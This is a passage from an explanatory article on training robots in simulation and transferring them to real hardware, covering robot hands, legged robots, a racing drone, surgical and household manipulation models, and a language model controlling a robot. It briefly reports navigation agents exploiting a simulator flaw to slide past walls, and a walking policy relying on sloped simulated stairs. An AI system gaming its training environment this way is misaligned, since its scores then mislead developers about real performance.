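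Nobody counted successes in these tests, so they do not show how much each disturbance hurt performance. Some disturbances were also less new than others. Training had never included a giraffe, but it had included random pushes on the cube, which is mainly what the giraffe does. A glove changes friction and the shape of the fingers, and training had varied both. In these cases the disturbance was new to the policy, but its effects were fairly familiar. This robustness is useful, but it is weaker evidence that the policy can handle unforeseen situations than OpenAI suggested in its tweet.

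A disabled joint is probably a better test, since the published list of randomizations does not include it. In simulated trials, the researchers froze a random joint after the hand had completed ten flips. The failure rate jumped, then gradually fell as the policy adapted, but performance did not fully recover. Even when the joint was frozen from the start, the policy never did quite as well as with a working hand.

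### Criticism of the claims

OpenAI's paper and announcement were both titled "Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the announcement misleading. According to Design News' *Rubik's Cube-Solving Robot Hand Sparks Debate in the AI Community*, his chief criticism was that an existing algorithm solved the puzzle. Akkaya and colleagues had said so in the paper and explained that the hard problem was sensing and control, not finding the moves. The Next Web's *Why a robot that can solve Rubik's Cube one-handed* also argued that handling the cube was by far the more impressive feat. This defends the research well, but a nonexpert could still easily have concluded from the title that the system had learned to solve the puzzle.

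Critics also complained that the announcement obscured the low success rate. The paper lists the result of every trial and explains why the 20% figure understates what the hand could do. The test sequence needed 26 quarter turns, the most that any position requires, and only about three positions require that many. A typical cube would need fewer, but the hand completed half the sequence in only 60% of trials, which shows that failures were common on easier scrambles too.

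The 20% rate also depended on the cube with built-in sensors. The researchers described this cube as a stepping stone that let them test the policy without errors from the vision system. When cameras measured the faces instead, the hand never completed the full scramble. Even with cameras, it relied on motion capture to track its fingertips and on a cube with a notch cut in each centre sticker. A robot outside the laboratory would have none of these aids, so the hand's dependence on them matters more for open settings than the argument over the title does.

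### The cost of too much variation

Learning to turn the block took about 3 years of simulated experience (1.5 hours on OpenAI's computers) without randomization and about 100 years (50 hours) with it. In a later experiment, Akkaya and colleagues trained policies from scratch with fixed ranges of different widths and found that wider ranges slowed learning. They suspected that with a hard enough task and wide enough ranges, a new policy would succeed too rarely to learn anything. ADR reduces this problem by starting with one simulator and adding variation only when the policy performs well enough.

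Varying the simulated physics can also make a policy perform worse on the real robot. If the policy cannot quickly identify which physics applies, it has to choose actions that work tolerably across the whole range, even when a better one exists for the real robot. Memory helps it identify the physics only if it has time to experiment safely. Developers can instead narrow the range by correcting the simulator with real measurements, or add real data to the training.

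### Simulated hands in 2026

OpenAI closed its robotics programme in October 2020, as Oitzman (2021) reported the following July in *OpenAI abandons robotics research*. Wojciech Zaremba, one of the company's founders, said that a lack of data had held the work back, so thirteen thousand years of simulated practice had evidently not removed the need for other data.

Researchers still use ADR to train robot hands. *EigenDEXplore* (October 2026) tests a method that uses human hand postures to guide a robot's exploration. One of its benchmarks is DeXtreme, a 2023 task in which an Allegro robot hand repeatedly turns a large cube to random orientations. After 2 billion frames of simulated training, the method averaged 12.3 successes in a row, the best of the methods compared. Another method, which restricted the fingers to combinations typical of human hands, did poorly, possibly because turning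 a large cube requires unusual finger positions. These scores come from simulation with a fixed, moderate level of randomization, so they measure how well each method learns the task but not how well the policies would work on a physical hand.

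## Walking robots and racing drones

OpenAI trained its robot hand for thousands of simulated years, but the hand still failed most of its full-length trials. Simulation training has worked much better for four-legged robots and racing drones. Their developers relied less on random variation alone, and either used real measurements to correct the simulator where it was most wrong or trained the policy to infer from the robot's movements what its sensors could not measure directly.

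### Learning how a motor behaves

ANYmal is a four-legged robot about the size of a medium dog. Each of its 12 joints has an electric motor that moves the leg through a spring. These joints withstand impacts well but are hard to simulate, because the torque they deliver depends on software, communication delays, friction and the state of the spring. An earlier model of the joints, based on engineering principles, had nearly 100 parameters.

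Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, replaced this model with a small neural network that predicts the torque from recent measurements:

$$\hat\tau_t = f(e_t, e_{t-1}, e_{t-2}, v_t, v_{t-1}, v_{t-2}).$$

Here $e$ is the difference between the joint's actual and commanded positions, $v$ is its velocity, and the three readings are 0.01 seconds apart. To collect training data, the researchers made the robot's feet trace waves of varying size and speed, and they also pushed the robot by hand. With 400 readings per second from each of the 12 joints, they collected over a million examples in less than four minutes.

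In the simulator, the policy outputs target positions for the joints, the network turns them into torques, and a standard physics program computes how the body moves. On recordings of the finished policies, the network's average error was 0.97 newton-metres, compared with 5.74 for an idealised motor that instantly delivers any torque.

The choice of motor model determined whether the policies transferred. Policies trained with idealised motors fell before completing a single step, as did those trained with an engineering model that the researchers had tuned for over a week. With the learned motor model, ANYmal walked for five minutes without a failure. A second policy ran at 1.5 metres per second, 25% above the robot's previous record, and a third got the robot back on its feet from all nine fallen positions in the test.

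The policies kept working for over three months while the researchers added about 2 kg to the robot and fitted a drive with a spring three times as stiff. Randomization probably helped, since training had used 30 versions of the robot with different masses and centres of mass. But ANYmal had walked only on flat ground in the laboratory.

### A teacher that knows the terrain

Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, took ANYmal outdoors. The robot guided its steps using only sensors for its joints and the motion of its body, without cameras or laser scanners. A policy trained by reinforcement learning directly on these readings could not walk on a simulated slope or cross a step.

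They therefore split the training into two stages. In the first, reinforcement learning trained a *teacher* that received information available only in simulation, including the exact height of the ground at nine points around each foot, the friction, the contact forces and any outside pushes. In the second, a *student* learned to imitate the teacher using only the sensor readings from the last two seconds. The teacher compresses its extra information into a list of numbers $\bar l$ and chooses an action $\bar a$. The student produces its own versions, $l$ and $a$, and training minimises

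$$(\bar a - a)^2 + (\bar l - l)^2.$$

During this stage the student controls the simulated robot, while the teacher computes what it would have done in the same situation. The student therefore also learns how to act in the awkward positions its own mistakes lead to.

The student can often match the teacher because the ground affects the robot's movements. If a front foot hits a step, for example, the leg's joints stop short of their targets. The student then lifts that foot higher on the next attempt, a reflex that nobody programmed, and also raises the hind legs more. When another network was trained to decode the student's internal features, its estimate of the height of the ground ahead rose after such a collision. This required memory. In simulation, policies with longer memories climbed higher steps, and a sideways force pushed the policy with two seconds of memory off course by 35.5%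 less than the one with 0.02 seconds.

The simulator contained hills, steps and stairs, and it kept adjusting them so that the robot succeeded between 50% and 90% of the time. All of the simulated ground was rigid, but the real ANYmal crossed mud, moss, snow, loose rubble, thick vegetation and running water. In a forest comparison, it never failed with the new controller but often failed with an older one. Two of the robots completed four 60-minute missions without a failure in the Subterranean Challenge, an underground search competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In the laboratory, ANYmal climbed steps of up to 13.4 cm with a 10 kg load, nearly a quarter of its total weight, although training had never included a load.

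Lee and colleagues concluded that simulating the full variety of the physical world may not be necessary. Their results are better evidence for this than OpenAI's test with the stuffed giraffe, because the robot walked on real terrain for hours. Mud was an unknown unknown, since nothing in the simulator represented it. The robot probably coped with mud and snow because they affected it in ways it had practised, such as a foot slipping, stopping early or meeting the ground at an unexpected height. But the robot is blind and can't detect a cliff before stepping off it, and Lee and colleagues wrote that it will walk off one if commanded to.

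### Estimating hidden conditions in half a second

Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *RMA*, developed a related method called *rapid motor adaptation* for the A1, a relatively cheap 12 kg robot from the company Unitree. It separates the task of walking from that of estimating the current conditions. In simulation, a list $e_t$ of 17 numbers describes the robot's load, the strength of its motors, the friction and the local height of the terrain. One network, $\mu$, compresses this list into eight numbers, and the walking policy $\pi$ uses them to choose an action:

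$$z_t = \mu(e_t), \qquad a_t = \pi(x_t, a_{t-1}, z_t),$$

where $x_t$ is the measured state of the robot. Reinforcement learning trains both networks together. The real robot does not know $e_t$, so a third network estimates $z_t$ from the states and actions of the previous half second. Its training minimises the squared error $\|\hat z_t - z_t\|^2$, which the researchers can compute because the simulator supplies the right answer.

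The estimate works because the difference between the robot's commanded and actual movement depends on the conditions. It does not have to identify every physical cause. If a heavy load and weak motors require the same correction, for example, the policy does not need to distinguish them.

In simulated tests, rapid motor adaptation succeeded 73.5% of the time. A policy trained with ordinary domain randomization succeeded 62.4% of the time, and one that received the true $z_t$ succeeded 76.2% of the time. Rapid motor adaptation thus closed about four-fifths of the gap between those two policies. Estimating the 17 physical values directly gave a success rate of only 56.5%. The test conditions went only slightly beyond the training ranges. For example, loads went up to 7 kg instead of 6 kg.

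The real A1 met conditions that differed much more from the simulation. Training had included uneven ground, but no sinking ground, vegetation or stairs.

| Real terrain | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Sand, mud and tall vegetation | 100% |
| Oily plastic sheet, with plastic over the feet | 90% |
| Piles of cement and pebbles on a sideways slope | 80% |
| Steps down along a hiking trail | 70% |

The robot also carried loads of up to 12 kg, its own weight, with a high success rate. Its failures came partly from sudden drops on stairs and from rocks that blocked several legs at once. The robot cannot use half a second of history to detect a drop before reaching it, and Kumar and colleagues concluded that a truly reliable walking robot would also need vision.

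### Combining sight and touch

Vision can also introduce errors. In *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (2022), Miki, Lee and colleagues gave ANYmal a map of the ground's height, built from laser or camera measurements. On this map, a shiny metal floor appeared as a trench and overhanging branches as tall obstacles. Soft grass looked like solid ground, and snow sometimes left the map empty.

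The researchers again trained a teacher with perfect information and a student without it, but this time they added errors to the student's map. The map had ordinary noise in 60% of training episodes, large offsets in 30%, and was practically useless in 10%. They designed these disturbances to imitate failures common in field use, so they had foreseen the kinds of sensor error the robot would meet.

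The student combines the readings from its body, the map and its memory into a preliminary belief $b'_t$. It then computes a set of weights $\alpha$, each between 0 and 1, which control how much of the information from the map, $m_t$, passes directly into the final belief:

$$b_t = g(b'_t) + \alpha \odot m_t.$$

The symbol $\odot$ means that each weight multiplies the corresponding number, and $g$ is a small network. In one test, the robot stepped on a block of foam that looked solid. When the foam gave way, the robot's internal estimate of the ground's height fell, and the estimate stayed low after the foot left the block. With its sensors covered, the robot bumped into the first stair and then climbed the rest.

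With a working map, the robot reliably climbed steps of up to 30.5 cm, while the success rate of the earlier blind controller dropped at 20 cm. The robot also walked twice as fast on flat ground, at 1.2 metres per second.

Miki and colleagues then took the robot on a 2.2 km loop over the Etzel, a Swiss mountain, with 120 metres of ascent, slippery ground and tree roots. It finished without a fall in 78 minutes, close to the 76 minutes a hiking planner suggests for people. The researchers stopped it only to change batteries and reattach a shoe. In the Subterranean Challenge final, four robots using this controller covered more than 1,700 metres through tunnel, urban and cave courses without a fall, and their team won.

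The robot still had weaknesses. When the near edge of a gap hid what lay beyond it, the policy acted as if the ground continued, so the robot could step off and fall. It also could not free a leg from a narrow hole or climb onto a high ledge, since these require movements very different from walking. Earlier, the vertical faces of stairs in the simulator had sloped slightly because of how the program stored terrain. The policy learned to use the slope and did poorly on real stairs until the researchers rebuilt the simulated ones from boxes.

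### From four legs to two

Researchers now use similar methods for humanoid robots. Shi's lecture slides *Sim2Real Robot Learning*, which cover work up to 2026, describe a system called FALCON that merges the teacher and student stages. The policy receives only readings from the robot's own body. During training, a second network that evaluates the policy's actions also receives the body's true velocity and the forces on the robot's hands. The robot doesn't need this second network after training.

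Other projects start from recordings of people. ASAP and BeyondMimic, both from 2025, adapt a human movement to the robot's proportions and train a policy in simulation to reproduce it. OmniRetarget (2026) uses this approach for parkour, including a flip off a wall. During the flip, the robot rotates at up to 890 degrees per second and relies only on its internal sensors. The flip shows how agile these robots have become, but it is a rehearsed movement, so ANYmal's hours on unfamiliar ground are better evidence of robustness in open settings.

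It is also hard to tell which parts of the training matter most. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) noted in *Bridging the Reality Gap* that transfer methods had not been tested on the same hardware. Using a single humanoid, they compared several methods, including randomized physics, memory, simulated delays and random pushes. Few earlier experiments had isolated one cause as clearly as the test of ANYmal's motor model.

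### How Swift corrected its simulator

A walking robot can often recover from a bad step, but a racing drone flies close to its physical limits, where a small error can end in a crash. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, a drone built to race human champions on a 75-metre circuit with seven square gates. Earlier autonomous drones had approached expert speed only with outside cameras that measured their position almost perfectly. Swift raced with its own camera, motion sensors and computer.

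One part of Swift estimates its position and speed. It tracks the drone's movement from camera images and motion readings, then corrects the accumulated error whenever it detects a gate whose position it knows from a map of the track. The other part, a small neural network, turns this estimate and the position of the next gate into commands for thrust and rotation. The researchers trained this network as follows:

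1. They trained a first policy in an ordinary simulator, which took 50 minutes on one workstation.
2. They flew it around the real track three times, for about 50 seconds in total. An outside motion-capture system guided the drone and recorded its true position, while the drone's own sensors recorded their estimates.
3. They compared these recordings with the simulator to learn two sets of errors, one in the predicted movement and one in the drone's estimate of its own state.
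4. They added both sets of errors to the simulator and trained the policy further.

For the movement errors, they used a method called nearest-neighbour regression. Let $s$ be the drone's state and $c$ its commanded thrust. The corrected simulator finds the five recorded moments most similar to $(s,c)$ and adds their average error to its own prediction:

$$a_{\text{corrected}}(s,c) = a_{\text{sim}}(s,c) + \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\left(a_i^{\text{real}} - a_i^{\text{sim}}\right),$$

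where $a$ is the acceleration. If the real drone accelerated on average 2 m/s² less than predicted in those five moments, for example, the simulator now subtracts 2 m/s².

The errors in the drone's estimate of its state were less repeatable, partly because fast flight blurs the camera image. The researchers therefore fitted a Gaussian process, a statistical model that can generate many plausible error curves consistent with the recordings. They trained the policy on many of these curves, which change smoothly, as real drift does. A second round of real flights and retraining brought almost no further improvement.

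Kaufmann and colleagues did not randomize the drone's physics. In simulated tests with either more realistic aerodynamics or realistic sensor errors, Swift's approach succeeded, but a policy trained with domain randomization could not complete a lap. The researchers acknowledged that the comparison favoured Swift because only Swift had used real flight data. When they gave the rival methods the same data on sensor errors, those methods got further around the track, but only Swift completed it reliably.

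### Races against three champions

The human pilots practised on the track for a week and flew drones with the same weight, shape and propulsion as Swift's. Each race lasted three laps.

| Opponent | Races | Swift's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Alex Vanover, 2019 Drone Racing League world champion | 9 | 5 |
| Thomas Bitmatta, two-time MultiGP International Open World Cup champion | 7 | 4 |
| Marvin Schaepper, three-time Swiss champion | 9 | 6 |

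Swift won 15 of the 25 races, and its fastest time was half a second better than the best human time. If the races were independent, its underlying win rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 41% to 77%. The results therefore show that it could compete with champions, but not that it would reliably beat them.

Four of Swift's ten losses followed collisions with the opponent, four followed collisions with a gate, and in the other two it was slower. Swift could not perceive its opponent and always aimed for the fastest expected time. A human pilot with a clear lead could slow down to reduce the risk of a crash, but Swift took the same risks even when it was well ahead.

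Swift also had some physical advantages. It reacted in about 40 milliseconds, compared with 220 for expert pilots, and it could measure its own acceleration, which a pilot on the ground cannot feel. But its camera delivered only 30 images per second, compared with 120 for the pilots.

Kaufmann and colleagues noted that Swift had not trained to recover from a crash, whereas human pilots could hit something at full speed and carry on if the drone still worked. Swift also needed the track to look as it had during training, so a change in the lighting could make it fail. The team suggested training the gate detector and the model of sensor errors in more varied conditions.

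### Many landscapes and one track

ANYmal and Swift both benefited from a few minutes or less of real data. Hwangbo and colleagues measured ANYmal's motors, which stay much the same wherever it walks. Kaufmann and colleagues measured errors that depended on the drone, its sensors and the track, so their corrections made the simulator more accurate where Swift would fly but might not hold on another circuit. Swift's victories are therefore strong evidence that simulation can produce expert performance in a known place, but weak evidence about open settings.

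The walking robots' results are more relevant to open settings, because the same policy worked on many kinds of ground without further training. But the task stayed the same. A person or another program chose the direction, and the policy only had to move ANYmal that way without falling.

Walking transfers more readily than handling objects, partly because, as Shi notes, tasks and rewards are relatively easy to define for walking and hard to define for dexterous manipulation. Another reason is that simulators simplify physical contact. Aljalbout and colleagues describe how real materials deform and alternate between sticking and slipping, while simulated contacts can produce unstable grasps or unrealistic motion. They consider these errors particularly harmful in manipulation.

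Walking depends on contact too, but it usually tolerates small errors. If a foot lands a centimetre from its target, it can still support the robot, which can correct the mistake with its next step. A finger that is a centimetre off may miss the object or knock it out of reach. A walking robot also mostly controls its own body, which engineers can measure in advance, whereas a robot that handles objects must deal with a new shape, weight and surface each time it picks something up.

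## Robot arms

Researchers have run the same robot-arm policies in simulation and on real hardware, which shows how far developers can trust a simulated score. Developers can also train policies on recordings of other robots in other rooms, and many now combine these recordings with simulation.

### A surgical assistant trained in simulation

During open surgery, a surgeon pulls tissue aside with a retractor, a metal tool with a hooked end, and an assistant then takes the tool and holds it still. In *SimRetract*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm to take over the retractor from the surgeon's hand. The gripper has to close on a short exposed part of the shaft without moving the retractor, because movement can let the tissue slip back.

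The policy started as π0, a *vision-language-action model*, which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. Its developer, the company Physical Intelligence, had already pretrained it. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned it on 1,500 simulated demonstrations and no real ones. A program generated these demonstrations using the tool's exact position, which only a simulator can supply. The design has several features meant to help with transfer:

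- **Mask:** The policy sees only the retractor, because a mask blanks out the rest of the wrist camera's colour and depth images. On the real robot, an existing vision model called SAM 3 finds the tool.
- **Plane direction:** The policy also receives an estimate of which way the flat face of the shaft points.
- **Recovery:** In 1,000 of the demonstrations, the arm starts from a position that is off course and corrects itself.
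- **Smoothing and standoff:** The arm follows a smooth curve to a point 3 cm from the grasp, then moves straight in. This leaves room for small errors.
- **Dropout:** Training sometimes blanks the images and the plane direction together, mostly near the tool, where real sensors tend to fail.

Two surgeons each chose 25 positions for the retractor in an artificial abdomen, and the team recreated all 50 for every version of the policy. A trial counted as "grasped" if the robot still had the tool after the surgeon let go. It counted as "held" only if the tissue also stayed where the surgeon had put it. The researchers tested the full system and seven versions that each lacked something:

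| Version | Grasped in simulation | Grasped in reality | Held in reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 94% | 90% | 78% |
| No dropout | 96% | 88% | 68% |
| No recovery demonstrations | 80% | 78% | 34% |
| Half as many grasp positions | 82% | 58% | 18% |
| No plane direction | 84% | 76% | 58% |
| No mask | 88% | 22% | 12% |
| No smoothing | 86% | 54% | 42% |
| No standoff | 84% | 68% | 36% |

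The full system transferred well, given that it had not been trained on this task with a real robot. It did benefit from some real data, because SAM 3 and π0 were both pretrained.

### Choosing a design by its simulated score

Removing the mask lowered the grasp success rate by 6 percentage points in simulation and 68 on the real robot. The drop in simulation was three trials out of 50, which could easily be chance. On the real robot, successful grasps fell from 45 to 11. In 29 of the 39 failures, the robot touched the tool, the surgeon's hand or the artificial abdomen too early.

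The simulated training scenes contained a hand and a patch of tissue, but no abdomen, surgeon or operating room. Without the mask, these first appeared in the policy's input on the real robot. The simulated test could not reveal this weakness because its scenes lacked them too.

Judged by its effect on the simulated score, the mask was the second least useful of the seven features, so a team relying on simulation might have dropped it to avoid running an extra vision model. Of the 28 possible pairs among the eight versions, the simulated grasp rates put 14 in the right order and 13 in the wrong order, with one tie. Simulation correctly identified the two best versions, but it misordered 12 of the 15 pairs among the other six.

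Part of this is noise. With 50 trials, a success rate near 85% is uncertain by about 10 points either way, so the simulated test could not reliably distinguish most of the versions. More trials would have reduced the noise, but the simulation would still have lacked an operating room background. More detailed measurements did not help either. Without the mask, the grasp typically moved the tip of the simulated tool by 6.2 mm, slightly less than the 6.7 mm with the full system.

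A simulated test with cluttered backgrounds absent from training might have exposed the problem, but the developers would have had to suspect that backgrounds mattered before they could build one.

Wang and colleagues also tried two real retractors that the simulator had not included. The robot held the tissue in 64% of trials with a retractor that had a similar flat shaft, and in 50% with one that had a round handle. With the round handle, the gripper often closed before reaching the tool. The researchers suspect that the policy treated a wider outline as a sign that the tool was closer. That shortcut would have worked throughout training, since every simulated retractor had the same shape.

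### Testing a simulator as a predictor

To find out whether a simulator predicts real results, researchers run *paired trials*, in which the same policy attempts the same task from matching starting positions in both places. They then compare the simulated scores $s_i$ with the real scores $q_i$, usually by computing the correlation

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)(q_i-\bar q)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)^2\,\sum_i (q_i-\bar q)^2}},$$

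where $\bar s$ and $\bar q$ are the averages. If the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, $r$ is 1. That can happen even if every simulated score is 0.2 too high, so researchers also report the average size of the difference. To choose between policies, a developer mainly needs the simulator to rank them correctly.

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Genie Sim Benchmark*, compared simulated and real performance on 22 combinations of robot and task, including sorting, stacking and handling towels. They recreated each real layout in simulation and used the same scoring criteria and number of trials for both. The simulated and real scores had a correlation of 0.97 and differed, on a scale from 0 to 1, by 0.04 on average and 0.11 at most. For 14 of the combinations, adjusting the simulator to match measurements of the real equipment reduced the average difference from 0.055 to 0.044,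 although it got worse for one task.

For the eight versions of SimRetract, the correlation between simulated and real grasp rates is only about 0.29. Two differences in what the two studies tested probably explain much of this contrast.

Yang and colleagues trained a separate policy for each task, so their correlation shows mainly that tasks that were hard in reality were also hard in simulation. It doesn't show that the simulator can rank different policies for the same task. Suppose two policies score 0.70 and 0.74 in reality. If the simulated score were 0.04 too high for the first and 0.04 too low for the second, their order would reverse. Errors of that size would hardly affect a correlation across tasks whose scores ranged from 0.2 to 1.

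Second, their policies had learned from real demonstrations, so they could not have adapted to the simulator's flaws. A policy trained in a simulator can come to depend on those flaws, and that dependence will then raise its score in tests in the same simulator.

In a well-known example, navigation agents trained in a simulator where hitting a wall at an angle made them slide along it instead of stopping, and they learned to use this to get past obstacles. A real robot that tried this would just hit the wall. *Sim-to-Real Room-Mediated Object-Goal Navigation with ROS 2 and Nav2* (Chua, Scicluna and Paul, 2026) cites a 2020 study by Kadian and colleagues as evidence that such agents take shortcuts through non-navigable space. It also cites work from 2022 suggesting that a less detailed simulator can sometimes produce better real-world navigation, so added realism does not guarantee better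 transfer.

Chua and colleagues tested a program that searches a building for a named object. It succeeded in 53.9% of simulated searches and, on Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot Spot, in 30 of 66 real ones (45.5%). The true success rate on the robot could plausibly be anywhere from 34% to 57%, a range that includes the simulated rate. But the simulated searches took place in virtual homes and the real ones on a university floor, with different objects and altered software settings, so the similar averages are weak evidence that the simulator predicts real results.

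In two trials, an operator had to stop the robot as it tried to walk through glass. In five others, it entered an area that was off limits. It never found the microwave, the projector or the whiteboard marker.

### Mixing real and simulated demonstrations

Developers who have a few real demonstrations can train on them and on simulated ones at the same time. This is called *co-training*. Maddukuri, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim-and-Real Co-Training*, trained policies to imitate demonstrations by minimising

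$$\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{sim}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{real}},$$

where each $\mathcal{L}$ is the average of $-\log \pi(a \mid o)$, which is small when the policy gives a high probability to the demonstrator's action $a$ after the observation $o$. In practice, $\alpha$ is the chance that the next training example comes from simulation. The trade-off resembles the one that Ben-David and colleagues analysed, except that $\alpha$ here is the weight on the source data.

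They tested six tasks, three on a robot arm in a kitchen and three on a humanoid at a table, with 50 real demonstrations per task for the arm and 20 for the humanoid. For each task they also built a "digital cousin", a simulation with the same goal and kinds of object but no exact match in appearance or physics. People demonstrated the task in this simulation, and a program cut the demonstrations into segments and adapted them to new object positions. This produced 10,000 simulated demonstrations per task for the arm and 1,000 for the humanoid. They also used existing simulated demonstrations of many kitchen tasks, which had been created without the real set-up in mind. For the arm, these included looser versions of the three test tasks.

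| Training data | Average real success |
|---|---|
| Real demonstrations only | 45.3% |
| Real and existing simulations | 76.8% |
| Real and digital cousins | 81.1% |
| All three | 83.2% |

Much of the gain came from one task, closing a cabinet door, where success rose from 10% to 100%. Without that task, the average would still have risen from about 52% to 80%.

Success depended on the proportion of real to simulated data. For moving a cup, with 20 real demonstrations and 1,000 simulated ones, the best simulated share of the training mix ($\alpha$) was 0.99, and success fell from 95% to 60% when the researchers raised it further, to values such as 0.999. At 0.99, training uses each real demonstration about half as often as each simulated one. At 0.5, it would use each real one 50 times as often, which probably encourages the policy to memorise them. At 0.999, it would use each real one only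 a twentieth as often, leaving the policy little real data to correct the simulator's errors.

Co-training also helped in situations missing from the real demonstrations. Maddukuri and colleagues removed every real demonstration in which the object started in the middle of the work area, then tested the policies with objects placed there. With co-training, success rose from 11% to 28% on the arm and from 43% to 100% on the humanoid. The simulated demonstrations included those positions, so the result shows that simulation can fill a gap developers know about. They also tested the arm on eight new categories of object, such as carrots and sponges. This was closer to a test of unforeseen situations, because at most one of the categories could have been in the digital cousin. Success rose from 33% to 50%.

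These experiments compared co-training with training on real data alone, but not with training on simulated data alone. *Zero-HLM* (2026) includes that second comparison, for humanoid robots that walk and handle objects. On one task, policies trained on 100 real demonstrations and 800 simulated ones succeeded in 55% of trials, but a policy trained only on 800 simulated ones did better. According to the paper, remaining visual differences between real and simulated images may have limited the benefit of mixing them. The evidence is thin, with only 20 trials per task, but it suggests that adding real data does not always improve a good simulated data set.

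The benefit also depends on the model. In *RoboMIND 2.0* (2025), one model's real-world success rate on a hard task rose from 50% with equal numbers of simulated and real demonstrations to 70% with five simulated demonstrations for every real one. An older type of model had a 0% success rate on the two hardest tasks whatever the mix.

### Cleaning homes that the robot has never seen

Physical Intelligence took a different route to unfamiliar places with π0.5, the successor to π0. It trained the model on many kinds of real data, most of which did not come from the robots it was meant to control. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, wanted a wheeled robot with two arms to tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes where it had never been. They had about 400 hours of recordings of such robots in about 100 homes. These made up only 2.4% of the examples in the first stage of training. The rest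 came from:

- robot arms fixed in place in a wider range of homes;
- various robots in laboratories, doing tasks from folding shirts to grinding coffee;
- images from the web with captions, questions and answers, or the locations of objects;
- robot recordings that people had labelled with the current step, such as "pick up the pillow".

A second stage focused on household tasks. It left out the laboratory recordings and added sessions in which people guided the robot through a job by choosing spoken-style instructions one at a time.

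A single network can learn from all this because it treats text, images and movements as parts of one sequence. When the robot works, the network first chooses the next step in words, then the movements for that step:

$$\pi(a, \hat\ell \mid o, \ell) = \pi(a \mid o, \hat\ell)\;\pi(\hat\ell \mid o, \ell).$$

Here $\ell$ is the overall instruction, such as "clean the bedroom", $o$ is what the robot observes, $\hat\ell$ is the chosen step, and $a$ is a short series of movements. Web data contains no robot movements, but it can help the robot choose the step. Recordings of other robots can help with the movements.

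Black and colleagues tested π0.5 in three real homes that were not in its training data. Its jobs included putting dishes in the sink and clothes in a laundry basket. Each job took about two to five minutes, and the researchers scored the share of steps the model completed. They report consistent success in all three homes, though Physical Intelligence also described the model as "far from perfect".

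The researchers ran their more detailed comparisons in mock kitchens and bedrooms, which were also new to the model. To measure the effect of seeing more homes, they trained models on wheeled robots' recordings from between 3 and 104 locations, keeping the number of different examples the same for each model. Performance generally improved with more locations. At 104, the model did about as well as one trained on recordings from the test homes. This suggests that unfamiliar rooms did not cause most of its remaining mistakes on these jobs, since training in the same rooms would have removed such mistakes.

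The other training data mattered as much as the number of homes. A model trained only on the wheeled robots' recordings from all 104 locations did much worse, as did one trained only on recordings from the test homes. Leaving out data from either the fixed arms or the laboratory robots also lowered performance significantly, so what the model learned from other robots and other tasks clearly transferred in this case.

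Leaving out the web data made no significant difference to the household jobs, but it made the robot worse at picking out named objects from categories missing from its robot recordings. This is probably because web images show far more kinds of object. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) note in their survey *Physical AI* that a robot can recognise a new cup without having learned how to grip it.

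These are some of the best results for transfer to unfamiliar places. But Black and colleagues had prepared the system specifically for new homes, and the test jobs resembled those in training. The trials do not show, for example, what the robot would do if a child reached into the drawer it was closing. The system also had no separate collision detection.

### Later robot models

Physical Intelligence has since tried to improve both reliability and flexibility. In November 2025 it introduced π*0.6, which uses reinforcement learning on real tasks to raise success rates and speed. In April 2026 it followed with π0.7, which The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* describes as designed to recombine skills it learned separately. According to the website Live in the Future, π0.7 cooked a sweet potato in an air fryer although its training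 data contained only two episodes with an air fryer. In one, a different robot pushed the fryer closed, and in the other, a robot put a plastic bottle inside. Open settings require this kind of flexibility, but a single example does not show how often π0.7 achieves it.

Models of this type can still fail when a task changes slightly. *RoboBridge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists results from LIBERO-PRO, a simulated test that redirects the instruction to a different goal or swaps the positions of objects. OpenVLA, another vision-language-action model, succeeded in none of the trials, and π0 succeeded in 0.3%. On two of the sets with redirected instructions, π0.5 succeeded in 1% of trials. A model can therefore work in a new kitchen and still fail when a familiar scene requires a different action.

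Li and colleagues address this by putting a language model in charge. It writes a procedure for the task, checks the result of each step, and uses π0.5 for short movements. It revises the procedure after failures and keeps a revision only if tests show an improvement. A procedure developed in simulation can then serve as the starting point on a real robot, where the language model continues to revise it.

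### GPT-6 Astra presses a lift button

A general-purpose model can also control a robot without any robot-specific training. He, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Robot Manipulation with GPT-6-Astra*, connected OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to a two-armed robot on wheels and asked it to press a lift button. Astra looked at camera images, wrote short control programs, and checked new images after each movement. Its weights never changed, so anything it reused from earlier attempts had to come from files it could read.

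In simulation, Astra succeeded in all 30 trials from the standard starting point, but it was slow, averaging 17 minutes with only the basic controls. Describing the robot in words did not make Astra faster, but providing exact geometry and camera data cut the average to about 7 minutes. Providing a record of one successful attempt, with images matched to movements, cut it to about 5 minutes. That record also cut the completion time by roughly 60% when the robot started up to a metre from the original position.

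The researchers then used a real robot in a different lobby, with the button on the opposite side. The simulated robot's geometry reduced the average time by 53.0% compared with the basic controls, and the record of the simulated attempt reduced it by 49.9%. So a description or record made in simulation can help a model in a new place even if the model has never trained on it.

There were only 12 real trials, with three in each of the conditions behind those percentages. Even if all three trials in one condition had been faster than all three in another, chance alone would produce that result one time in 20. The measure of success was also generous. The real button was stiff and its light unreliable, so an operator counted the task as complete when the gripper touched the button. Astra kept adjusting until the operator reported success, so the times don't measure how reliably it could press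 a lift button on its own.

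## Game worlds built to train general agents

Trials on real robots are slow, so researchers usually run few of them. In a video game, they can test an agent thousands of times on levels it has never seen, and they know exactly what its training contained. Training and testing both take place in simulation, so the reality gap doesn't affect the results. Games are therefore a good place to measure how much variety an agent needs in its training, although success in a game doesn't show that the agent would succeed outside it.

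### How many levels an agent needs

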